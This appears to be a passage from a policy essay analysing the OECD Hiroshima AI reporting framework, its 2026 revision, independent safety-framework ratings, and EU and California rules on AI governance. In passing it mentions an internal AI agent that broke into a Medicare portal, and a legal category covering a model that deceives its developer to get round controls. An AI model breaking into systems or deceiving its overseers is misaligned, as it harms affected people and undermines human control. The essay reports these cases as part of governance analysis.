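Even then, the mismatch would not have shown that the report was false when OpenAI submitted it. Companies change their procedures, and describing a practice in April 2025 does not commit a company to following it in September 2026. The OECD's removal rule makes this less clear, because an organisation can lose its listing for acting out of line with its report, and the FAQ does not specify how long a report remains a fair standard for judging conduct.

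### What can independent ratings confirm?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, including all five frontier developers that reported to the OECD. The team works at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management.

The researchers used 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

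Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that combined the best provisions from all 12 frameworks would have scored 75%. Most companies could improve a lot by copying commitments that others have already made.

These are the governance scores for the five frontier developers:

| Company | Risk executive | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Governance overall |
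|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 12% |

Anthropic scored high for having a risk executive because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI scored well for its board committee because its framework lets the board reverse management's decisions, a power OpenAI did not mention in its report to the OECD.

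The internal audit column shows the limits of such ratings. OpenAI scored zero, although it told the OECD that its internal audits include a review of incident records. Microsoft scored highest of the 12 companies because its framework mentions independent internal audit, but its much longer report to the OECD does not. Someone who read only the frameworks and someone who read only the OECD reports would reach opposite conclusions about which company has internal auditors, though very likely both do.

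Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, partly to avoid favoring companies that publish a lot. But they sometimes write as if the frameworks described everything a company does. For example, they state that oversight by a board risk committee "exists at only three Providers", meaning OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean company Naver, but Microsoft told the OECD that it reports regularly to a board committee about responsible AI.

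The scores can also go out of date. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The team discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its ranking.

The ratings are particularly useful for tracking changes in wording. In its April 2025 report to the OECD, Google described a Responsibility and Safety Council whose decisions "inform releases". Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named that council and two others. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced all three names with "appropriate governance function". The council may well do the same work, but outsiders can no longer confirm from the framework that it has a role.

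The Future of Life Institute's risk governance indicator compares the published policies of eight companies with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under headings such as audit, oversight and risk culture. The comparison is a table of descriptions without scores. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not Microsoft or Amazon. The Institute found no published safety framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

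In its entry for Google DeepMind, the column heading refers to version 3.0 of the framework, but the entries on decisions and oversight, which name the three councils, are labeled "Version 2.0". A reader who misses the label could wrongly conclude that the current framework still names the councils.

The Institute does include some evidence of policies in use. It cites OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5, which says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and concluded that one version of the model had reached the "High" risk threshold. The documentation names the group that made a decision about a particular model, which OpenAI did not do in its report to the OECD, but it is still OpenAI's own account.

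Neither rating can confirm that a company follows its policies. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with good practices but little documentation, and overrate companies that make detailed commitments but ignore them. They also measured whether a framework contains a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well for hiring outside auditors even if those auditors were incompetent.

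Outsiders can sometimes see that a company has broken a commitment. xAI had committed to sharing its models' test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. But if a company promises to tell its board about a dangerous test result and then does not, the public may never find out.

### Was the framework ever meant for checking?

A supporter of the framework could object that this criticism applies the wrong standard. Bogen and colleagues write that the framework was designed to document and compare organisations' practices, not to evaluate how well those practices work. On this view, the reports help companies learn from one another, agree on terms and notice gaps in their own arrangements, even if no outsider checks the answers.

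This is a good reason for the OECD not to audit every report, but a weaker one for accepting answers that nobody could check. The OECD also says the framework promotes accountability, which is difficult if readers cannot tell whether an answer is true. Even a company that only wants to learn from the reports should care whether they are accurate, for example whether a committee it plans to copy has ever met.

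Bogen and colleagues propose that organisations disclose whether anyone independent has audited any part of their report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell which parts an outsider had examined and which rest on the company's word, and the OECD would not have to audit anything itself.

OpenAI told the OECD that an independent third party audits its security measures at least once a year, but it did not give the auditor's name, a date or any findings. It could have met most of this request by adding those details in one more sentence.

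A company could still choose a narrow audit or report only the flattering results, but it would have to name the auditor, who could object to a misleading summary. Small organisations without an audit could write "none", which would take seconds and be more useful to readers than a general statement of commitment to responsible AI.

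## Did the 2026 version of the form ask better governance questions?

The governance questions are better in the 2026 form, but they still have gaps. In version 2.0, the OECD asks who has the authority to deploy an AI system and who is ultimately accountable for decisions on risk, neither of which it asked in 2025. It also asks about boards, through a tick-box that a company can tick without explaining what its directors do. No question covers whether safety staff are independent of the teams whose work they assess.

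### What reviewers had asked for

Bogen and colleagues published their review of the first round in January 2026, four months before the OECD launched version 2.0. They suggested sub-questions for the parts of the 2025 form that seemed to invite vague answers. Four of their seven examples concern who is responsible for risk:

- Are safety teams independent of product teams and commercial pressures?
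- Who can make decisions in high-risk situations, and how does a problem reach them?
- At which points in a product's life does the organisation identify, document and approve risks, and which roles are responsible at each point?
- Does the board oversee the work?

The 2025 form had no direct question on any of these. The table shows how far version 2.0 covers them, with decision authority and escalation in separate rows.

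| Proposal | Version 2.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | 2.A asks who can decide to deploy a system and which sign-offs they need; 21.A asks who has final accountability | Adopted |
| Escalation paths | 7A asks about "escalation processes"; 23.A invites companies to say which incidents must reach senior leaders | Partly adopted |
| Board oversight | A tick-box in question 21 | Partly adopted |
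| Roles at each stage | 7 asks for practices at six stages, but not roles; 8A asks who oversees secure testing, "if relevant" | Partly adopted |
| Independence of safety teams | No question | Not adopted |

"Adopted" means only that the new form covers the point. The OECD (2026) also refined version 2.0 through a pilot with organisations from seven countries and took advice from individual experts, so some of the wording may have come from the pilot or the experts.

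Question 2.A is the biggest improvement. It asks for a brief description of how the organisation decides to deploy a model or system, including who has the authority, what evidence they need, who must sign off, and what safeguards must be in place first. Under the 2025 form, a company could write only that AI risk was part of its general risk management, but that answer would obviously evade 2.A.

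The question only covers the period up to deployment, though. Question 2.B covers how incident reports trigger corrective action afterwards, but not who can withdraw a model already in use.

Question 21.A asks which roles or bodies have "advisory versus decision-making authority". This distinction would have been useful in 2025, when Google wrote that its Responsibility and Safety Council's decisions "inform releases". Google could have written the same thing under 21.A, but readers would have noticed that it didn't answer the question.

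The missing question on independence matters because people with formal authority may not be free to use it. Suppose a head of safety must sign off every release but reports to the head of product, who also sets their pay. The company could answer 2.A and 21.A fully and truthfully and still leave readers with too much confidence in the sign-off. Question 21 has a box for an "independent advisory body", but that doesn't cover the independence of the company's own safety staff.

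Version 2.0 also has no question about internal audit or about what happens to people who break the rules. "Independent auditors" appear in lists of groups that a company might share reports or collaborate with, and 2.A mentions assurance as one kind of evidence a company might require before deployment. Readers cannot learn from either whether anyone has audited the company's governance. The OECD did not take up Bogen and colleagues' suggestion that organisations disclose which parts of their reports an independent party has checked.

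### The old questions and the new ones

Version 2.0, which the OECD presents as simpler, has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, but they come with more than 40 lettered follow-ups. All eight governance questions from the 2025 form have some counterpart in the new version, though three have moved out of the governance section.

| 2025 form | Version 2.0 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 4a, governance structure and policy updates | 21, 21.A | Tick-boxes for the bodies involved, then free text on authority and accountability |
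| 4b, staff training | 22, 22.A | Mentions confidential channels for raising concerns |
| 4c, communicating risk policies | 15.A | A tick-box in a list of published documents |
| 4d, incident records | 23, 23.A | Asks how the organisation uses its records |
| 4e and 4f, sharing information about risks and incidents | 3 to 3D | A table of possible recipients, then tick-boxes and free text |
| 4g, sharing research | 24, 24.A | Allows the answer "No" |
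| 4h, standards | 25, 25.A | A list of standards, then a description |

The OECD has largely fixed the first of the two drafting faults in the 2025 form. A company could previously answer question 4h with just "Yes", but under version 2.0 it must also say which standards it uses. An organisation that does not share research can now say so without contradicting the question.

Question 21 is an exception. It still asks how an organisation has embedded AI risk management in its governance, and it offers no option for "not yet". A small firm that has done nothing could leave the compulsory question blank or explain itself under "Other", but many would probably tick "senior management oversight" instead, since the founder presumably supervises the work.

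The 2026 form still has the second fault, packing several questions into one. Question 21.A covers advisory and decision-making roles, final accountability, and how often the organisation reviews its policies. A company can write at length about its annual policy review and skip the rest, as it could under 4a. Question 15 is worse because it uses one set of boxes to cover both whether an organisation publishes documentation on its systems and whether non-technical readers can understand it. A company that publishes documentation only specialists can understand has no correct box to tick.

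Version 2.0 makes a little progress on whistleblowing, which the 2025 form ignored. Question 22.A mentions "confidential channels to report concerns", but only as an example of a training method, so a company can answer the question by describing its online course without saying whether it has such channels.

Question 23.A, on incidents, invites companies to describe their "escalation thresholds", the point at which an incident must go to senior leadership or outsiders. Readers could learn a lot about accountability from a good answer, since leaders cannot take responsibility for incidents they never hear about. But the question is worded "You may indicate", so companies can leave the thresholds out.

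The 2025 form had a question on whether an organisation reported incident information publicly. In version 2.0, "Publicly" is one of several options for sharing "relevant information as appropriate", under a question that covers risks and vulnerabilities as well as incidents. A company that publishes notices about software flaws could tick "Publicly" without ever publishing information about an incident.

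The form also has no question about how quickly a company tells the people affected. OpenAI could repeat its delay over the Medicare breach without contradicting its answers in this part of the form, whichever boxes it ticked.

### What does a tick-box add?

For most of the governance questions, the company now ticks the answers that apply and then explains them in a text box. In question 21, it can tick board oversight, executive oversight, senior management oversight, a governance council or committee, an independent advisory body, or "Other". In 21.A, it describes how these fit together.

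According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 post on the new reports, the new form lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The ability to count is a real gain. Counting the boards mentioned in the 2025 reports would have meant little, because companies had volunteered that information. Now every organisation sees the same box. Each also states whether it develops models, develops applications or deploys AI, so a researcher could count how many model developers report board oversight and leave out the consultancies.

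A blank box is also more informative than an omission was in 2025, because the form now lists the option. If a company leaves "Board of Directors oversight" blank, the board may still have a role, since whoever filled in the form may have missed the box or not known the answer, but the blank is a reason to ask the company.

Tick boxes have another advantage, which may be accidental. A company cannot give a link instead of a tick, so a tick from 2026 will mean the same in 2028, even if the company rewrites its website, as Anthropic did.

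The tick boxes don't distinguish between different oversight arrangements. OpenAI's board committee oversaw risk decisions in 2025, while Microsoft's heard about progress and gave guidance, but both companies could tick the same box. A company whose directors get only a brief update on AI once a year could tick it too, because under the instructions companies need only say which bodies are "involved in AI risk governance". The OECD does not define "oversight" or explain how executive oversight differs from oversight by senior management.

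Companies can also see from the boxes what a good answer looks like. In 2025, respondents started with a blank page and had to think of the board unprompted. In 2026, they could quickly tick five boxes, and an organisation that wants to look well governed has an incentive to tick them all. The text in 21.A is therefore more valuable than the ticks, and anyone who publishes a count of the ticks should read it first.

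A ticked box is still the company's own claim, which the OECD does not check. However, an organisation that submits a report on the OECD's reporting website thereby confirms that it has obtained "all necessary internal authorisations". This makes it harder for a company to disown an answer as the work of a junior employee, although the company decides whose authorisation is necessary.

### How would the 2025 answers have fared?

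The frontier developers' first reports give a sense of how much more the new questions demand.

Anthropic answered 4a by giving its legal status and pointing readers to its website. That response would not answer 21.A at all, because it names no advisory or decision-making body and no one who is accountable. It would not answer 2.A either.

Anthropic's report did not say who decided on releases or whom they had to inform, though two sentences from its Responsible Scaling Policy would have covered both. The information was already public, so neither confidentiality nor lack of staff explains the omission. The 2025 form did not ask for it. The best argument for precise questions is that companies can sometimes answer them with almost no effort.

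OpenAI's 2025 report would have done better. It described an advisory group, management that makes the decisions and a board committee with oversight, which covers much of 21.A. It would still have fallen short on 2.A. OpenAI wrote that its safety tests inform "deployment gating decisions", meaning whether a model can go ahead, and that "relevant stakeholders" such as model developers, product teams and risk reviewers go through the results. It didn't say which of them, if any, can block a model, which a full answer to 2.A would include.

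A company can still answer any text question with "please see our website". That answer would meet the OECD's rules for the version 2.0 pilot as long as the link worked.

### Who reported in 2026?

The OECD's November post covers 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. On the OECD's website, all 31 have the same publication date, 2 October, so the list no longer shows when each organisation submitted its report.

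Sixteen of the organisations had reported in 2025 and 15 were new. They came from these countries:

| Country | Reports in 2026 (June to September) | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 9 | 0 |
| Japan | 7 | 9 |
| United States | 6 | 7 |
| Canada | 4 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 0 | 1 |
| Israel | 0 | 1 |

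France went from no reports to nine, probably in large part for political reasons. It held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. The French newcomers include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Italy and the United Kingdom, the other G7 members with no reports in 2025, still had none.

Four of the five frontier developers filed again: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google. Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own language models, reported for the first time.

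More than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral AI, had pledged to report when the OECD launched version 2.0. By the end of November 2026, more than half of them, including those two companies, had no 2026 report on the list. Anthropic had filed by then, although it was not on the list of pledges. Amazon's only report became a year old on 31 October 2026, which gives the OECD grounds to remove it from the brand page. Mistral had not reported in 2025 either.

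Small organisations in France, Japan, South Korea and the United States submitted four more reports in November, bringing the year's total to 35. The OECD moved the deadline for inclusion in its next analytical report from 1 September to 15 January 2027, so Amazon and Mistral AI still have time to be included.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

AI agents are systems that plan and act with some independence, for example by using software tools or sending messages. They make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm, because an agent can take a harmful step that nobody at the company chose or saw.

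Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026). Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks, and 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life.

So six organisations use or sell agents without reporting any specific way to spot what could go wrong. Nobody could have counted them from the 2025 reports, since the old form did not mention agents. Some of the six may have sensible practices that they did not write down, but the structured questions now show which organisations to ask.

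A firm with fewer than ten employees gave one of the better answers. It says it assesses each AI tool for what it can reach and "what it could do without human action". Eight of the 26 organisations describe this broader kind of assessment, which covers an agent's tools, data and surroundings as well as the underlying model. This matters for human oversight because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a payment system.

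The form is weaker on the oversight itself. Question 14.A has a single box for "Human oversight or interruptibility mechanisms", which covers requiring approval for sensitive actions, passing problems up to a person, and having a way to interrupt the agent. These safeguards are very different, since approval comes before the agent acts, while the ability to interrupt it helps only if somebody is watching. A company with only one of them can tick the box, and the question has no compulsory text field for explaining the answer.

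The OECD also does not ask who is accountable for what an agent does, beyond the general question in 21.A. It does not ask whether the controls cover agents that a company uses only internally, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal. A company could accurately describe strict controls on its commercial agents and leave out its internal ones.

### A process without any risks in it

A company can complete much of version 2.0 without naming the risks it considers most serious. In question 1, it can tick a box saying it maintains "an internal taxonomy" (a list of risk types) without showing the list. Question 1A asks how the company decides when a severe risk becomes unreasonable, but specific examples are optional. Question 7 asks what the company does at each stage of a system's life, from planning to monitoring, but not which risk each practice is meant to reduce.

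In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should state which AI risks they face and which measures address them, so that outsiders can judge whether those companies are managing the most important risks. They call the Hiroshima framework an initial attempt to standardise disclosure, but describe it as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

The researchers checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 types of AI risk. The sample included the top 100 companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Companies in the roles that experts considered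 most responsible for a risk were no more likely than other companies to acknowledge it.

The study does not test version 2.0. The researchers searched company websites in January and February 2026, before the new form existed, and their sample excludes unlisted developers. But the study does show that large companies often leave out serious risks when nobody asks about them specifically, and version 2.0 mostly does not ask about those risks specifically.

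Frontier developers' answers were also incomplete, though not the weakest. In 2025, OpenAI listed eight areas of risk, including help with chemical and biological attacks, privacy, and unclear responsibilities when other companies build on its models. It described measures against some specific harms in other answers, but readers had to match the measures to the risks themselves, and it did not say who was responsible for each one.

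The criticism matters for accountability as well as safety because a company cannot hold anyone responsible for a risk it has not identified. A short table would be enough, with one row for each major risk and columns for the main safeguard and the role responsible. For example, a row might read: "The model helps someone break into a computer network; we block such requests and monitor for misuse; the head of security." Companies might reasonably object to publishing details that would help attackers, but this row contains no such details.

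Saeri and colleagues compare AI disclosure today with the early years of climate reporting, when companies used inconsistent formats and researchers had to piece the results together. Common standards came later, and then legal duties. They cite research showing that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the UK required them to report. This is encouraging evidence that disclosure can change behaviour, but the law required those companies to report a measured quantity, whereas organisations using version 2.0 voluntarily describe their own committees.

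## Why do companies report, and what does it add to what the law requires?

Companies told researchers that they reported to win the trust of governments, customers and the public, to influence regulation, and to get their departments to agree on how to govern AI. There is still little evidence that reporting changed how any frontier developer handles risk. The European Union and California have introduced legal duties for the largest developers that partly overlap with the framework.

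### Who were the reports for?

For their University of Tokyo study, Ema and colleagues asked people at 11 reporting organisations in April and May 2025 who their disclosures were for. The interviewees described five audiences.

| Audience | Examples | What companies hoped to gain |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | The OECD, G7 partners | Visibility, and recognition that they follow emerging global norms |
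| Policymakers | Ministries, regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules |
| Business and technical partners | Corporate customers, outside developers | Clearer contracts, and clarity about who answers for which risks |
| The general public | Shareholders, citizens, students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand |
| Their own staff | Employees | A shared understanding of AI governance |

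The reports differ so much partly because companies write them for different audiences. A supplier writing for corporate customers tends to describe its tests in technical detail, because engineers and compliance officers will read the report. A company writing for regulators has more reason to explain who manages risk. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report, which would take one line and leave readers with less to guess.

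Staff benefited from preparing the answers, because departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and clarify roles. In a summary on the OECD's website, Ema and colleagues write that many companies valued this preparation as much as the published report.

The framework may improve accountability most by leading companies to notice gaps in responsibility as they draft their answers. For example, a company might discover, before anything goes wrong, that its legal department and safety team each thought the other had the final say on releases. But the study gives no real example of a company finding such a gap or reassigning a responsibility.

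The interviews also have limits. They lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company, and some covered several companies at once. Most of the interviewees had drafted the reports themselves, and people tend to think work they have just done was worthwhile. Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese and four were American. Anthropic did not take part. Neither did any of the three reporting organisations with fewer than ten employees, so the study provides little evidence about what a very small firm gains.

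### What did the Brookings survey add?

Bogen and colleagues received 110 survey responses from researchers, public interest groups, developers, deployers and policymakers. Researchers were the largest group. Bogen and colleagues also interviewed some of the framework's designers.

About half of the respondents were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail. The true level of awareness is probably lower. The team used a convenience sample, recruiting whoever was easy to reach through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI governance are more likely than most to have heard of an AI governance framework.

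Bogen and colleagues agree with the Tokyo study on the internal benefits of reporting. They write that it can help organisations clarify responsibilities, identify gaps and bring scattered policies together. However, they combine the survey with their interviews and their reading of the reports, and do not say how many companies experienced each benefit.

### Why did so many of the form's designers not report?

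Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the form went on to report. Bogen and colleagues treat this as a sign that the incentives are too weak, especially for organisations that know the framework well.

The figure looks a little less damning because three of the nine members that did not report in 2025 had less reason to report as AI developers. They are DFKI, a German research centre; LNE, a French testing laboratory; and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The other six are Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenText. Eight of the 14 member companies reported, if Google's report also counts for Google DeepMind.

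Neither study records a reason specific to any of the nine. Bogen and colleagues describe two general barriers besides the staff time that reporting takes and the small gain in reputation. Some specialised firms thought the framework was mainly for companies that train large models, and developers may not know whether policymakers will use their answers.

Weak incentives might explain why Meta did not take part in the framework, but that is a guess. Neither a lack of staff nor a belief that the framework was for other companies can explain it.

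Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers should count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. That would give companies a much more direct reason to report than general goodwill. One of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said that interest from shareholders and institutional investors could also strongly motivate companies.

### Does reporting change what companies do?

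The argument that it does has four steps:

1. A company tries to answer a question and notices that it has no good answer.
2. It fixes the gap.
3. Other companies and customers read the report and compare it with others.
4. Companies with weaker practices copy better ones, and practices converge.

The first step has the most evidence, though nearly all of it comes from the companies. It probably doesn't happen at every company, because some mostly rearranged text they had already published, and Anthropic answered most questions by pointing to its website. A company can do either without looking closely at who makes decisions.

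There is much less evidence that reporting leads companies to change their governance than that it helps them notice gaps. Noticing that nobody has the authority to stop a release is easier than giving someone that authority, because another executive may not want to give up control over releases. Bogen and colleagues recommend asking companies how their governance has changed, whether because of the framework or for other reasons. The answers would still be self-reported, but they would describe specific changes.

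On the third step, companies do read one another's reports. Several people interviewed for the Tokyo study had done so and remarked on how much the level of detail varied. Neither study identifies a customer who chose a supplier because of its Hiroshima report. Dion Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that large companies already favour suppliers that can demonstrate disciplined testing and safeguards. That is plausible, but he was commenting on a proposed US government review of AI models.

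A company that reads its competitors' reports closely may still find little worth copying, because it is hard to adopt a safeguard without knowing what it is for. Saeri and colleagues studied large listed companies and found that 71 of the top 100 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but that companies rarely linked a measure to a particular risk.

There is no good evidence yet for the fourth step. Researchers could compare the answers of organisations that reported in both 2025 and 2026, but the questions changed between the two rounds. A company that mentions its board for the first time in 2026 may have done so only because the form added a tick-box for it. Changes in governance can also have causes other than reporting. OpenAI's board committee gained stronger powers between the rounds, but this was a result of the company's restructuring rather than its reporting.

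The claim is a reasonable hypothesis, particularly for companies that had never written down how they govern AI. It is weakest for frontier developers, which already had published policies and staff to write them.

### Useful common language, or publicity?

Business groups make a different case for the framework, one that holds even if it changes no one's conduct. Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's policy work, called it a "promising potential tool" the day before the first deadline. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) argues that a common format makes companies' measures easier to compare, and that compatible rules help companies that operate in several countries.

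Salesforce, which reported in 2025 and contributed to version 2.0, goes further. Paula Goldman, its Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, called fragmented regulation "the real threat" in a July 2026 post on the OECD's website, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. The post describes a common framework and language as critical now that companies use AI agents.

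This argument has some merit, because a company that has to define "risk" differently for five governments spends money on lawyers that it could spend on testing. But the argument is about lower costs, which would benefit companies even if their governance stayed the same. Companies also have an interest in showing governments that voluntary reporting works.

However, the reports may mainly serve as publicity. Bogen and colleagues warn that if readers cannot see how companies carry out the practices they describe, the reports may look like "one more compliance effort or public relations exercise". Brand strategy was among the companies' motives for reporting, which gives this concern some support.

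A report can be true even if the company published it for good publicity. A company that publicizes its release committee has more to lose if a journalist discovers that the committee never meets. But this risk discourages false claims only if the claims are specific enough to check, and most claims in 2025 were not.

### What does the EU require companies to write down?

The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models four main duties: to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties do not mention boards. The governance detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with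 the Act.

A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute summarises the people and bodies this involves:

- a board committee or independent body that oversees risk management;
- at least one member of the management body who supports and monitors it;
- someone, such as the head of internal audit, who gives the board assurance that the processes are adequate.

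Signatories to the EU Code must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, computing power and information. They must promote a healthy risk culture, for example by protecting staff who raise concerns and making risk assessors structurally independent. The Code covers internal audit and the independence of safety staff, which version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form still leaves out.

At least once a year after releasing a model, signatories must review whether they followed their own framework and record any breaches and the reasons for them. An organisation can complete the Hiroshima form without mentioning such breaches.

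The main reader is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Signatories must give the office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. The public is in a weaker position. When the final text came out, a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency provisions, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

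The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, puts the maximum fine for model providers that break the Act at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Signing the EU Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act, and a company that declines to sign can show compliance in other ways.

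### What does California require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's article *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act's main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

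These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include how the company sets up "internal governance practices" to make sure it follows the framework, and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally.

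The Act does not require a company to describe its board, name an officer or have an internal auditor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could describe its governance almost as vaguely under the Act as in the 2025 form.

The Act gives directors some information that management might prefer to keep from them. Large developers must let staff who work on these risks report dangers or breaches anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. A report that accuses an officer or director is not shared with that person. The Hiroshima form has nothing comparable.

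Companies must publish the framework but can redact it to protect trade secrets or security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or follow the framework and making materially false or misleading statements about it.

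Before passing the bill, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee. A single $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the Act's upper tier, so embarrassment may deter companies more than the fine.

| | Hiroshima version 2.0 | EU Code and AI Act | California's Act |
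|---|---|---|---|
| Governance content | Oversight bodies, who can approve a release, who is ultimately accountable | Who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks systemic risk | Internal governance practices, in as much detail as the company chooses |
| Who sees it | Anyone | The AI Office, unredacted | Anyone, with redactions |
| Who enforces it | The OECD, through its brand page | The European Commission | The state attorney general |
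| Maximum penalty | Removal from the page | 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the Act | $1 million per violation |

California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are far more precise than the "when appropriate" in OpenAI's 2025 report. But they probably would not have applied to the Medicare breach, because most categories in the Act's definition require deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

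### One document for both laws

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the new legal requirements. The document is both OpenAI's published framework under California's Act and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code, which the company has signed.

OpenAI's document, written for two legal regimes, is clearer about responsibility than a voluntary questionnaire in one respect. It names the legal entities that must comply, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. A regulator needs this information to know which company to fine. The document also states that the directors of the Irish company oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

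The document is less informative about release decisions than OpenAI's 2025 report to the OECD. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and that a model within acceptable limits "may be approved", but does not say who approves it. The section on responsibility takes up less than a page and refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for more detail. The 2025 report at least outlined the roles of the advisory group, management and the board committee in its own text.

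OpenAI also does not explain who sits on the Irish board or whether the board could stop a release in Europe that the parent company wanted. The public document does not identify anyone in the assurance role that the EU Code describes. The version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may include both pieces of information.

OpenAI gives much more detail about how the policy can be changed than about who may release a model under it. It lists the officers who can propose changes, including the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

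OpenAI's own framework has one clear advantage over the Hiroshima report, because the company has to follow it. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can sue.

### What does the voluntary report still add?

The framework mainly adds disclosures from organisations that California's Act and the safety chapter of the EU Code do not cover. Those two apply to a small number of model developers, and not to a public transport operator such as RATP that only uses AI, or to a consultancy with nine employees, although the EU has separate rules for some uses of AI. Such organisations may never have had to explain in public who is responsible for their AI systems.

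The framework also reaches more countries. Japanese companies can report in the same format as American and French ones, whether or not they sell models in Europe. However, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima Process but whose organisations could not report under the OECD's location rules.

All the reports are in one public place, and they cover more than catastrophic risk. Someone comparing the documents that the law requires from companies would have to find the public ones on separate websites, and could not read what the companies sent privately to the AI Office.

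Companies already covered by EU law can reuse some of their compliance work when they report. *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 post on the OECD's website by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the EU rules cover. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the rules, which is a little under half of all the questions, so reporting would still take these companies some extra effort.

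For frontier developers, the most valuable addition is question 2.A, on who has authority to deploy a system. California's Act does not directly require developers to disclose this, and under the EU Code such information mostly goes to a regulator. A developer that answered the question properly would give the public information that neither the Act nor the Code guarantees them.

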